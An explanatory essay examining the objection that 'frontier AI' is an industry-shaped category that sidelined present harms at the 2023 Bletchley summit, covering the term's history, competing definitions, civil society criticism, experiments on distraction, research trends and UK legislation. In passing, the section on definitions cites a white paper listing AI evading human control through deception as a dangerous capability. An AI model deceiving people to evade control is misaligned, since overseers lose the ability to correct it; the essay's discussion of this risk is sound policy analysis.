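# The objection that "frontier AI" is an industry-defined framing that sidelines present harms

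## What does "frontier AI" mean, and where did the term come from?

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 the UK government organised an international summit around the term. Critics objected that the category came from the companies making those models, and that it left out the AI systems already harming people. In *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues ask the underlying question of who gets to define the agenda.

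The UK held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The hosts capped it at around 100 participants to keep it small. Representatives of 28 countries attended, along with company leaders and AI experts. In the Bletchley Declaration, they agreed to support scientific research into AI safety (Centre for Future Generations, *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*).

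*AI Safety Summit*, the introduction the UK government published before the summit, named two kinds of risk as the focus. One was misuse, such as a hostile group using new AI capabilities to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control, in which advanced systems stop acting in line with human values and intentions. Officials left bias, misinformation and job losses to other forums, and civil society groups attacked that choice in open letters.

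The summit had five objectives:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act
- a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
- areas for joint research, including ways to evaluate what models can do
- a demonstration that safe development would let people use AI for good worldwide

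Three of the five mention frontier AI by name, so a good deal hung on what the phrase covered.

### Danger or capability

Two older terms help explain "frontier AI". A foundation model learns from broad data, and developers can adapt it to many different tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are familiar examples. Narrow AI does one task or a small set of tasks, such as reading number plates or sorting job applications. Both of the main 2023 definitions of frontier AI start by requiring generality, so they exclude hiring filters and face-matching systems, however much harm they cause.

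After that, the definitions differ. In the July 2023 white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues defined frontier models by their possible danger, as highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples were helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, spreading persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. They stressed the word "could" because they wanted safety rules to apply before anyone knew whether a given model had such abilities.

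They also deliberately excluded narrow models, even lethal ones. As an example, they cited a drug-discovery system that researchers used to search for poisons. It generated more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. They reasoned that more targeted law would suit such a tool better, because whoever builds it intends the harm or can at least foresee it.

For the summit, the UK government defined frontier AI relative to existing models, as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Officials cared about these models because of their potential danger, but danger was not part of the definition. The summit's scope also included narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering, but excluded low-risk narrow systems and less advanced foundation models.

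The two tests give different answers for GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues did not classify it by name, but they judged that the foundation models then in public use did not yet appear to have capabilities as severe as those they had in mind. They advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. In *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit that it labelled as not a statement of policy, the UK government counted the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard as frontier AI.

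The objection changes depending on whether "frontier AI" includes current models. If it includes ChatGPT, then a biased or false answer from ChatGPT is a harm from frontier AI, and a summit on frontier AI could in principle have addressed it. If the frontier starts with the next generation of models, the term excludes almost all present harms by definition.

Some people close to the summit confused the two definitions. Five days before it opened, *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit (1-2 Nov 2023)* (Caetano and Simpson-Young, 2023) combined them, requiring a model to be both cutting-edge and possibly dangerous. It concluded that the GPT-4 in ChatGPT did not qualify, but that an early version OpenAI kept in-house did, because it would explain how to build a bomb when asked. This advice to the summit's participants contradicted the host's own discussion paper,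 which treated ChatGPT as in scope.

The definitions also diverge over time. A 2023 forum post, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, points out that a future model could be very powerful by 2023 standards and still trail the leading models when it is released. Anderljung and colleagues' definition would presumably include that model, but a relative definition would not. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review covering 69 terms for advanced AI, treats this exclusion as a defect for lawmaking. As the leading models improve, rules based on a relative definition stop covering the models left behind, which keep whatever harmful abilities they had.

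Anderljung and colleagues admitted that defining frontier AI by danger creates a problem for regulators, who would have to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Some co-authors preferred to define the frontier by new and broad capabilities. The group also suggested a compute threshold, which would cover any model whose training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. They put it at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which they estimated would cost close to $100 million or more in computing alone. They said their main definition was too imprecise for regulation, and legislators have since written their own definitions.

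### How the phrase travelled

The phrase is older than any of these documents. Shortly before the summit, Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, searched for its origin in Nexis, a news database, from 2006 onwards, and published the results in Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023). Most matches were irrelevant sentences about AI as the next or the final frontier. Relevant uses began around 2018, and several came from Chinese news sources. In March 2018 *China Daily* reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, had promised to train researchers for "frontier AI-related science issues". A month later *CIO Magazine* described China as ahead in frontier AI research such as deep learning.

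Nerlich searched Scopus, a database of academic articles, and found nine uses of "frontier AI". The earliest was from 2019, by Chinese authors writing about medicine. Nerlich also found three articles that used the longer form, "frontier artificial intelligence". The first, also written by Chinese researchers in 2019, was about finance and listed expert systems among the frontier technologies. Expert systems, which are programs that follow hand-written rules, were already decades old.

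"Frontier" was an ordinary adjective here. The *Oxford English Dictionary* records that sense in a 1955 example about guided missiles. The 2019 medical paper did call for special guidelines on frontier AI in its field, so the link to governance is not entirely new. But none of the passages Nerlich quotes gives a criterion for which systems count as frontier AI. The two databases show that the phrase was in circulation five years before Bletchley, but they cannot establish its first use, and Nerlich noted that the Chinese sources needed more research.

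The definitions appeared in quick succession in 2023. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) "loosely" defined the frontier as models that come close to or exceed the average capabilities of the best existing ones and that differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. On 7 June, the UK government announced its summit in a press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, which already referred to "frontier systems" and described OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as the three most advanced frontier AI labs. Anderljung and colleagues published their paper a month later.

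On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, which OpenAI and Google each published as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), described it as an industry body for safe and responsible development that would support safety research, identify best practices and share knowledge with policymakers. A news report from the same day, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be* (Confino, 2023), described the Forum as a trade organisation and perhaps the first true AI lobby.

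The Forum defined frontier models as large models that can do many kinds of work and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes every existing model, yet the Forum requires its members to already deploy frontier models. The government's later definition is very similar but says "match or exceed", which allows products already on sale to qualify. Officials said they had built on definitions from civil society and companies, without naming any. The resemblance suggests that the Forum's definition was one of them but does not prove it.

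Meanwhile, a UK government body had adopted the label. In April 2023 ministers promised £100 million for an expert team called the Foundation Model Taskforce. In June they put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge, with a remit to lead safety research and seize the opportunities of foundation models (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). On 7 September the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce and explained the change in its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Hogarth wrote that more capable systems might increase threats to cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that the name should reflect those risks. Ministers gave Parliament much the same explanation twelve days later (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023).

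The new name narrowed the focus from a broad technical class to its most capable models and to severe risk. When it changed the name, the government defined frontier models by danger, as highly capable foundation models with the potential to "severely threaten public safety and global security" (UKTN, 2023). Nerlich traced that definition to a July blog post by Anderljung and two co-authors for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research organisation. Within two months, by the end of October, the government was using the capability definition for the summit, and that definition closely tracks the industry's.

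The Frontier AI Taskforce did not keep its new name for long. On 2 November, the technology secretary wrote to the House of Lords about the body's next form, the AI Safety Institute (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*).

### Did OpenAI coin it?

Nerlich's search for the term's origin began with an argument on social media. On 16 October 2023 the government posted the agenda for the summit's opening day. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, replied that ministers had let the industry set the agenda and that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for a source. He said the first proper definition he could find was in the July white paper, which had a few OpenAI co-authors "but predominantly others". He understood that the phrase had been in use earlier.

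Stilgoe was wrong about the phrase, as the uses from 2018 show. His claim is more defensible when applied to the policy category, and the author lists are the best evidence for that version.

The July paper has 24 authors. Four list OpenAI as an affiliation, and a fifth, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard, worked on it as an OpenAI contractor. Two more are from Google DeepMind, one is from Microsoft, and one is from Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere. Most of the others work at universities, think tanks and policy institutes, and two are at a law firm. Ó hÉigeartaigh was therefore right by head count.

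OpenAI played a larger part in the paper than its number of authors suggests. The paper credits three people with the fullest contribution, which covers writing, research, convening and setting the direction: Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI. OpenAI also published the paper on its website. But a note on the first page warns that authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by any author's employer, which is plausible because the authors openly disagree over the definition.

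Ó hÉigeartaigh's candidate was not the first definition either. Shevlane and colleagues had offered one in May, which Anderljung and colleagues quote in their appendix. That earlier paper is better evidence for the critics than anything in the exchange, because 13 of its 21 authors worked at companies whose models were under discussion: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic.

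The record therefore supports a weaker claim than Stilgoe's. The phrase is older than the companies' use of it in 2023. But their staff helped write the definitions that brought it into policy, and four of the companies then used the word "frontier" in the name of their own industry body.

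## Did the Bletchley summit leave out the systems already causing harm?

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions, coordinated the letter with Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights. Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, a research group, also signed, as did the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*.

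In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, Cantwell-Corn quotes the signatories' complaint that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks from frontier AI, systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The signatories wanted ministers to deal with algorithms that fire workers, lenders that profile people by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, policy manager Abby Burke added that UK public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias "on a massive scale".

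The complaint that the summit focused on the wrong systems is separate from the complaint that companies had too much power over that choice. Officials might have chosen the wrong systems without any influence from companies, or companies might have steered them to the right ones.

On the summit's first day, some attendees published more detailed demands in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), signed by seven organisations and five individual experts. They wanted governments to start by enforcing laws that already applied to AI, then to require independent testing, give people redress when systems go wrong and let regulators impose sanctions. They cited a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy lapses and other harms.

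This argument is stronger than the letter's because it does not depend on frontier risks being remote. The signatories argued that laws and institutions for present harms are also the groundwork for dealing with later ones. If so, even a government worried mainly about the future would have reason to build them now.

### Capability or context

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had made the argument about scope in September. In *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) wrote that a system's risk depends on where people use it as well as on its capabilities. A model far behind the frontier can do unexpected damage in a new setting, particularly if nobody has tested it there or consulted the people it affects. They also called the frontier a poor target for regulation, because it keeps moving and there was no agreed way to tell which models were on it.

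They also warned that defining AI safety around extreme risks would leave out every existing system. The summit's eventual definition of frontier AI avoided this by including the best models already on the market. The complaint about a moving target matters less for a two-day meeting than for a law, because companies need to know whether a law applies to them.

The point about context is harder to answer, because capability is an unreliable guide to harm. But the most capable models could still need rules of their own, and Anderljung and colleagues had given a reason to think they do. Rules for particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure, regulate identifiable users. A general-purpose model can also reach criminals and hostile governments, whom no sector regulator supervises, and its developer may not know everything it can do. A government could therefore need rules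 about both context and capability, since they address different problems.

The UK government's answer, given in its introduction to the summit, was that misinformation, bias and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's domestic policy. It named the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process, and for its own domestic policy it pointed to its white paper on AI regulation. The summit was meant to complement this work without duplicating it. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told MPs a week after the summit that it was "just one piece" of the government's approach, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023).

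This is a reasonable defence of one small meeting. But CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* points out that nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, had no seat in the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, mentions this to show how broad the summit was. It also means that leaving bias to the existing forums gave most of those countries no say in the discussion. The defence also depends on the other forums doing their share, and Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, pressed Donelan on the risks of AI already in use.

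Officials themselves did not keep strictly to the division. On 8 November, Clark's committee asked Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. He answered, "I think it is a safety risk" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, transcript, 2023).

Clifford also described a demonstration that government researchers gave at the summit. They varied the cues about social class in a user's messages to a model, and the model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class, so the researchers showed delegates a present harm from a current model.

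One of the eight roundtables on the first day was about integrating frontier AI into society. Its chair, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, signed the civil society communiqué the same day. The chairs' summaries, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), record the roundtable's view that known frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The UK government's discussion paper for delegates had a chapter on societal harms, with sections on bias, jobs and the information environment. The Bletchley Declaration also included fairness, privacy and bias mitigation among the matters countries needed to address, as Fortune (2023) reported.

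In an interview for *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023), Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's executive director, welcomed what she saw as a late shift in the summit's scope to include nearer-term risks. The shift was limited, since the roundtable on society was still about frontier AI and none of the eight summaries mentions hiring software, welfare scoring or face recognition. Clifford told the committee that delegates had not settled whether to treat bias and unequal economic effects as safety issues.

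US Vice President Kamala Harris argued for a broad definition of AI safety in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She called AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons "profound" threats, then described people whom AI was already hurting: an older man removed from his healthcare plan by a faulty algorithm, a woman threatened by an abusive partner with deepfake photographs, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether each case was not existential for the people involved, and proposed that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". The US, the host's closest ally, had in effect endorsed the critics' point about scope, although Harris spoke outside the summit and joined it the next day.

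### Four systems

The table uses four ordinary systems to show how far the objection holds. It sorts them by the summit's published scope and its two priority risks, misuse and loss of control.

| System | System within the focus? | Typical harm | Harm within the focus? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter that sorts job applications | No, it is narrow AI | Rejects suitable applicants from some groups | No |
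| Score that flags possible benefits fraud | No, it is narrow AI | Puts innocent claimants under suspicion | No |
| Face-matching system | No, it is narrow AI | Misidentifies people or helps to track them | No |
| Leading chatbot | Yes | Gives biased or false answers | Partly, through one roundtable and the discussion paper |

The summit's exception for narrow AI was for dangerous capabilities such as bioengineering, so it does not cover the systems in the first three rows. The benefits-fraud score is the most awkward case for the government, because Prime Minister Sunak had promoted this kind of system as a benefit of AI, yet his summit on AI risk did not cover it. A week before the summit, he had praised AI tools that could "clamp down on benefit fraudsters". Amnesty International objected that this ignored research showing that such systems discriminate and that their operators often misuse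 them.

The chatbot example shows where the critics overstated their case, because the summit did cover models such as GPT-4, and not all the risks on its agenda were remote. The misuse roundtable concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents already made it slightly easier for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design weapons. The roundtable on loss of control was about future systems, as critics had complained in the letter, and its members agreed that current models posed no existential risk.

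Suppose an employer builds a hiring filter on top of GPT-4. The government's glossary allowed for this, noting that frontier AI "can then enable narrow use cases". The filter would arguably be in scope because it contains a frontier model, but a rejected applicant would notice no difference from a filter built on a simpler one. This illustrates the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument, since the harm to the applicant depends on how the employer uses the software and hardly at all on which model runs it.

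The summit covered chatbots already in use, so the claim that it ignored existing AI is false. But the summit left out most narrow systems and most everyday harms, so critics would be about right to say that it ignored most of the AI that was making decisions about people.

Emran Mian, a senior official who gave evidence alongside Clifford, said press reports had "massively oversold" the split between groups worried about the present and groups worried about existential risk. That is a fair description of the people involved. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, signed the communiqué, and its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, was a summit delegate and one of six lead authors on the white paper on frontier AI regulation. Evidently an organisation could want rules for frontier AI and still object to a narrow focus on it. Davies and Birtwistle had also said the choice need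 not be zero-sum, because testing before release and greater accountability for developers would help with many kinds of risk. Despite this agreement, the hiring filter remained outside the summit's scope.

### Who had a seat, and who gained

The signatories' complaint about power was partly about who was invited. The UK government published the names of 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 from industry and related organisations. Half of those 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The list included the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, but no trade union and none of the letter's three coordinators. It supports the signatories' description of civil society's involvement as "selective and limited", but not the stronger claim that the government shut civil society out.

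Counting organisations also makes the balance look better than it was. The 46 included large universities, the RAND Corporation and Cohere's research arm. The government used a separate invitation list for the second day, which included nine AI developers. According to the AI Now Institute, Kak was one of three civil society representatives who attended that day. Vidushi Marda, a delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, told Perrigo that most of the consequential decisions were opaque "even though we are in the room". When an MP asked why the creative industries had no place, Donelan replied that the summit was short and focused on frontier AI, so not everybody could attend. Here the category did affect who took part, because the narrow subject made a short guest list easier to justify.

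In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) told ministers and company executives that people at the summit were treating ever-larger models as inevitable. Larger models need more chips, cloud computing and data, and a few companies control the supply: Nvidia for chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft for cloud services. Policy that assumes models will keep growing therefore strengthens these companies. Kak told Perrigo there was "a complete industry capture of this conversation". If industry sets the tone, Kak argued, even a call for regulation will produce rules that entrench the industry.

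Company staff helped write the definitions of "frontier AI", which supports the suspicion. But a category's origin does not settle whether it is useful. Aircraft engineers know a great deal about metal fatigue, and a safety rule on it is not wrong just because a manufacturer's engineer drafted it. "Frontier AI" is a useful category if the models it picks out share risks that call for shared rules. Its origin is a good reason to check who benefits from it.

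Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. To show that this happened at Bletchley, a critic would need evidence that the companies changed a government decision and that the change benefited them.

There is some evidence that the summit worked to the developers' advantage, since it produced no binding rules. The nine developers agreed to let governments test their next models before release, but Clifford told MPs that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Kak welcomed the momentum towards independent testing but called the voluntary agreement fragile, and asked what would happen to systems already on sale with known effects on jobs and privacy.

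There is less evidence of influence. On the eve of the summit, Donelan told a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities. This shows that the government was close to the industry, but not that the industry changed the government's mind. Sunak had already said in a speech on 26 October that the government would not rush to regulate, because it would always presume in favour of innovation and could not sensibly write laws for something it did not yet fully understand. A government that believed this might have settled for voluntary testing even without lobbying, so the outcome fits Sunak's stated views as well as it fits industry capture.

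*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines techniques that AI companies present as answers to public concerns and argues that these also serve as a means of legal influence. Critics who say that industry captured the agenda need to identify a mechanism of this kind. The paper's examples include tools for protecting privacy and limiting bias as well as alignment techniques and evaluations, so moving the agenda from frontier risks to present harms would not by itself keep companies from shaping it.

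Anderljung and colleagues had themselves warned of regulatory capture. They wrote that regulators need expertise held largely by private companies, so rules informed by it may favour industry. They also warned that licensing could concentrate power in licensed companies, and wanted governments to be able to act against abuses of market dominance. They thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and said governments should "urgently" address the risks of current AI systems.

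These caveats are evidence that the paper was not simply a company manifesto, but they are weaker as protection, because a warning in a list of limitations binds nobody. A licensing scheme could burden the leading companies and still help them if smaller rivals found the cost harder to bear. The paper's remedy for capture included "detailed input from academia and civil society" before governments began to implement its proposals. That is close to what the letter's signatories said they had been refused.

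### Rights instead of risks

Some critics thought a longer list of risks would not fix the problem. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that even a focus on risks might be "overly helpful to corporations at the expense of people". On her account, a regulator who thinks in terms of risk starts with what the technology might do badly, while one who thinks in terms of rights starts with how to protect people.

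Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who attended the summit and signed the communiqué, gave an example of what the first approach can miss. Discussion of the risks that frontier models pose to society left out the harm done to data labellers, who prepare the material models learn from. A chatbot could pass every safety test even if these workers were treated badly.

Mitchell was alarmed that companies had signed up so readily to the risk-based approach. Their readiness is weak evidence by itself. They may have signed because the promises required little of them, which would support Mitchell, or because they shared the concern.

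In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) made a similar criticism of Harris's much broader definition. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of US civil rights policy. In Murakawa's account, the Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by promising safety from "lawless violence". The phrase implied that lawful violence was acceptable, and reform narrowed to making the police more professional. Chen feared that "AI safety" would likewise reduce the politics of AI to audits, evaluations and risk mitigation, and leave companies' data collection and workers' loss of power unaddressed.

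An auditor can check, for example, whether the hiring filter rejects men and women at the same rate. Chen would also want to know why the employer is allowed to collect so much data on applicants, and whether applicants have any power to refuse.

A broad idea of safety can cover more than auditing AI systems. The communiqué's signatories wanted regulators to ask whether AI was the right tool for a task at all, and Davies and Birtwistle counted poor labour practices and market concentration among the harms that AI safety should cover. Chen's argument makes more sense as a prediction about how politicians will use the word "safety". Harris's announcements partly fit that prediction. They included a reporting programme for unsafe AI in hospitals, tools to identify AI-generated content and a new institute to set testing standards, but also an initial $200 million from ten philanthropies for aims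 that included protecting workers' rights.

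## Did attention to frontier AI come at the expense of present harms?

Frontier AI has "sidelined" present harms only if they received less concern, money or legislation than they would have if frontier AI had stayed out of the news. A summit can leave hiring software off its agenda without hurting anyone if hiring software gets attention elsewhere, which is roughly what the UK government said would happen.

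Attention to frontier AI could come at the expense of present harms in three ways. People who hear about catastrophe might worry less about ordinary harms, scientists and funders might move away from subjects such as bias, and ministers might drop a bill or narrow a public body's remit to make room for frontier AI. An experiment can test the effect on public concern by showing the warnings to only some people. There is no such control group for research or law, so the evidence there has to come from trends and from the reasons decision-makers gave.

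*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, points out that investment in AI and talk of extinction may have grown together only because ChatGPT set off both. Even if the talk did increase hype about AI, a critic would still have to show that the hype drew attention away from current harms.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*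 so that the groups would read about different topics in the same tone.

Participants then rated the risks. The first study used a single question that combined whether AI could cause a harm with whether it would. In the later studies, participants rated a harm's likelihood within ten years separately from its impact if it occurred, and in the third they also rated AI's capability to cause it. If existential warnings distract people from immediate harms, those who read the warnings should rate these harms lower than the control group does.

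| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harms (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark effects that stayed statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests. Only one estimate suggests distraction, the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, and it narrowly missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051). The larger third study found no such fall, but it recruited only Americans, so it did not retest the Britons. In that study, participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

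This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, but participants could rate every risk as serious, while a minister with one slot for a bill has to choose. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines rather than months of coverage. They tested warnings about existential risk, not the label "frontier AI", which, as the government used it, included chatbots already on sale. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says, more cautiously than the article's title, that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

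Google search data are consistent with the experiments. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the spring of 2023, when open letters and a statement on extinction put existential risk in the news. In a simple statistical model of the data, interest in existential risk is linked to slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For most other topics, the effect is indistinguishable from zero. But the model assumes that no hidden factor affected several of these searches at once, which is hard to believe for the year after ChatGPT's release.

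Existential risk may not compete much with present harms for public attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and to children did best. The researchers come from advocacy and policy organisations that want stronger action on AI, including on extinction risk, so the result did not favour their cause.

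They also note that AI ranks low on the public's list of problems, and that elites and institutions largely decide policy on issues the public gives low priority. So public worry about bias could hold steady while officials and companies turned to other issues.

### Research and funding

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the critics' best quantitative evidence. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which they sorted into eight subjects. Company research increasingly focused on testing models and on alignment, which means getting models to behave as people intend. The researchers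 reported that only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias.

They also searched the full collection for words linked to high-stakes uses and everyday failures, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and hallucination. Only about 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers matched, so company priorities cannot fully explain the low share. The gap was wider on some subjects, including misinformation. After adjustment for shared authorship, universities had 53 papers on that subject and companies had 8, although universities published only a little over twice as many papers overall.

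Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, meaning a focus on existential risk. They say OpenAI's early work included evaluations of models in use, and that its attention later moved to existential risks and profitable products. They did not test one cause against the other. The risk of a lawsuit gives a company a reason not to publish evidence that its product discriminates, and would do so even if nobody had ever worried about extinction.

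The sample also includes only papers that mention language models, generative models or similar terms, so it would miss most research on the critics' main examples, such as face matching and benefits scoring. And bias research can shrink as a share of a fast-growing field even if the number of bias papers holds steady or grows.

Grants offer a rough check on whether funding moved away from work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the wave of extinction warnings. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another group concerned with current harms, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. These grants show no immediate collapse in funding, but they cover only one funder and two recipients, and because foundations plan far ahead,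 a later decline would not appear in them.

The philosopher Seth Lazar rejects the idea that ethical work on future systems must take attention from current harms. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argues that the attention a cause attracts depends partly on political skill, so whether advocacy for one cause hurts or helps another is an empirical question. He adds that future harms might be worse than current ones, and that some work on them has to come early because society may not be able to develop remedies in time once a system is in use.

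Lazar's example is algorithmic bias, which is one of the critics' own concerns. Researchers warned that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and Lazar credits their warnings with keeping the damage below what people feared. If he is right, research on algorithmic bias is an example of successful work on harms that had not yet happened. But he gives no measure of the harm avoided, and some of the best-known bias research tested products already on sale.

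Lazar defends some speculation, but he wants researchers to start from plausible extensions of existing systems and institutions, and he calls an exclusive focus on extinction a bad choice. His argument is a good answer to the claim that attention is always zero-sum, but it is weaker for a parliamentary timetable, which is close to zero-sum.

### Laws and public bodies

The British legal measure most likely to have been lost to the focus on frontier AI was a duty on regulators to have regard to principles such as safety, transparency and fairness. The government's March 2023 white paper, which ministers cited when they left bias to domestic policy, relied on existing regulators to apply these principles. In it, the government said it expected to introduce the duty by law "when parliamentary time allows". The King's Speech, which lists the government's planned bills, came five days after the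 summit and contained no AI legislation. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the UK could fall behind, according to Research Live's *UK risking being 'left behind' on AI regulation without new laws* (2023).

On 13 December, Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government planned no AI bill that session. Clark asked what harm there could be in a one-clause bill requiring regulators to have regard to the government's own principles. Donelan said it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect alone, and that rushing could stifle innovation. She said the government had instead invested in AI safety, secured an agreement on testing models before release, and set up an institute to do the testing.

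That last answer is some evidence of displacement, since Clark asked about regulators across the economy and Donelan talked about frontier models. But she cited the same testing to explain why frontier models did not need a law yet either. Her permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, gave a different reason for waiting: regulators mostly had the legal powers they needed. Data protection law already required fairness and non-discrimination, for example, so the gap was in guidance.

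Labour took office in July 2024 and promised requirements for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", as Edwards and Bond report in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. This fits the critics' account better, because the planned law would not have covered the hiring filter. But that law was not passed either. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* called such a bill "conspicuously absent" from the May 2026 programme. That autumn the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. For three years, then, Britain passed no general AI law for either set of risks, and a shared reluctance to burden a growing industry explains this better than competition between the two.

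The balance began to shift in October 2026, when the government proposed a new clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament about plans for testing advanced models and responding to incidents involving AI agents. He mentioned deepfake fraud and nudification tools, but not bias or discrimination. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images without consent. Ministers still acted on some present harms while attending to frontier AI, but discrimination by employers and public bodies was not among their priorities.

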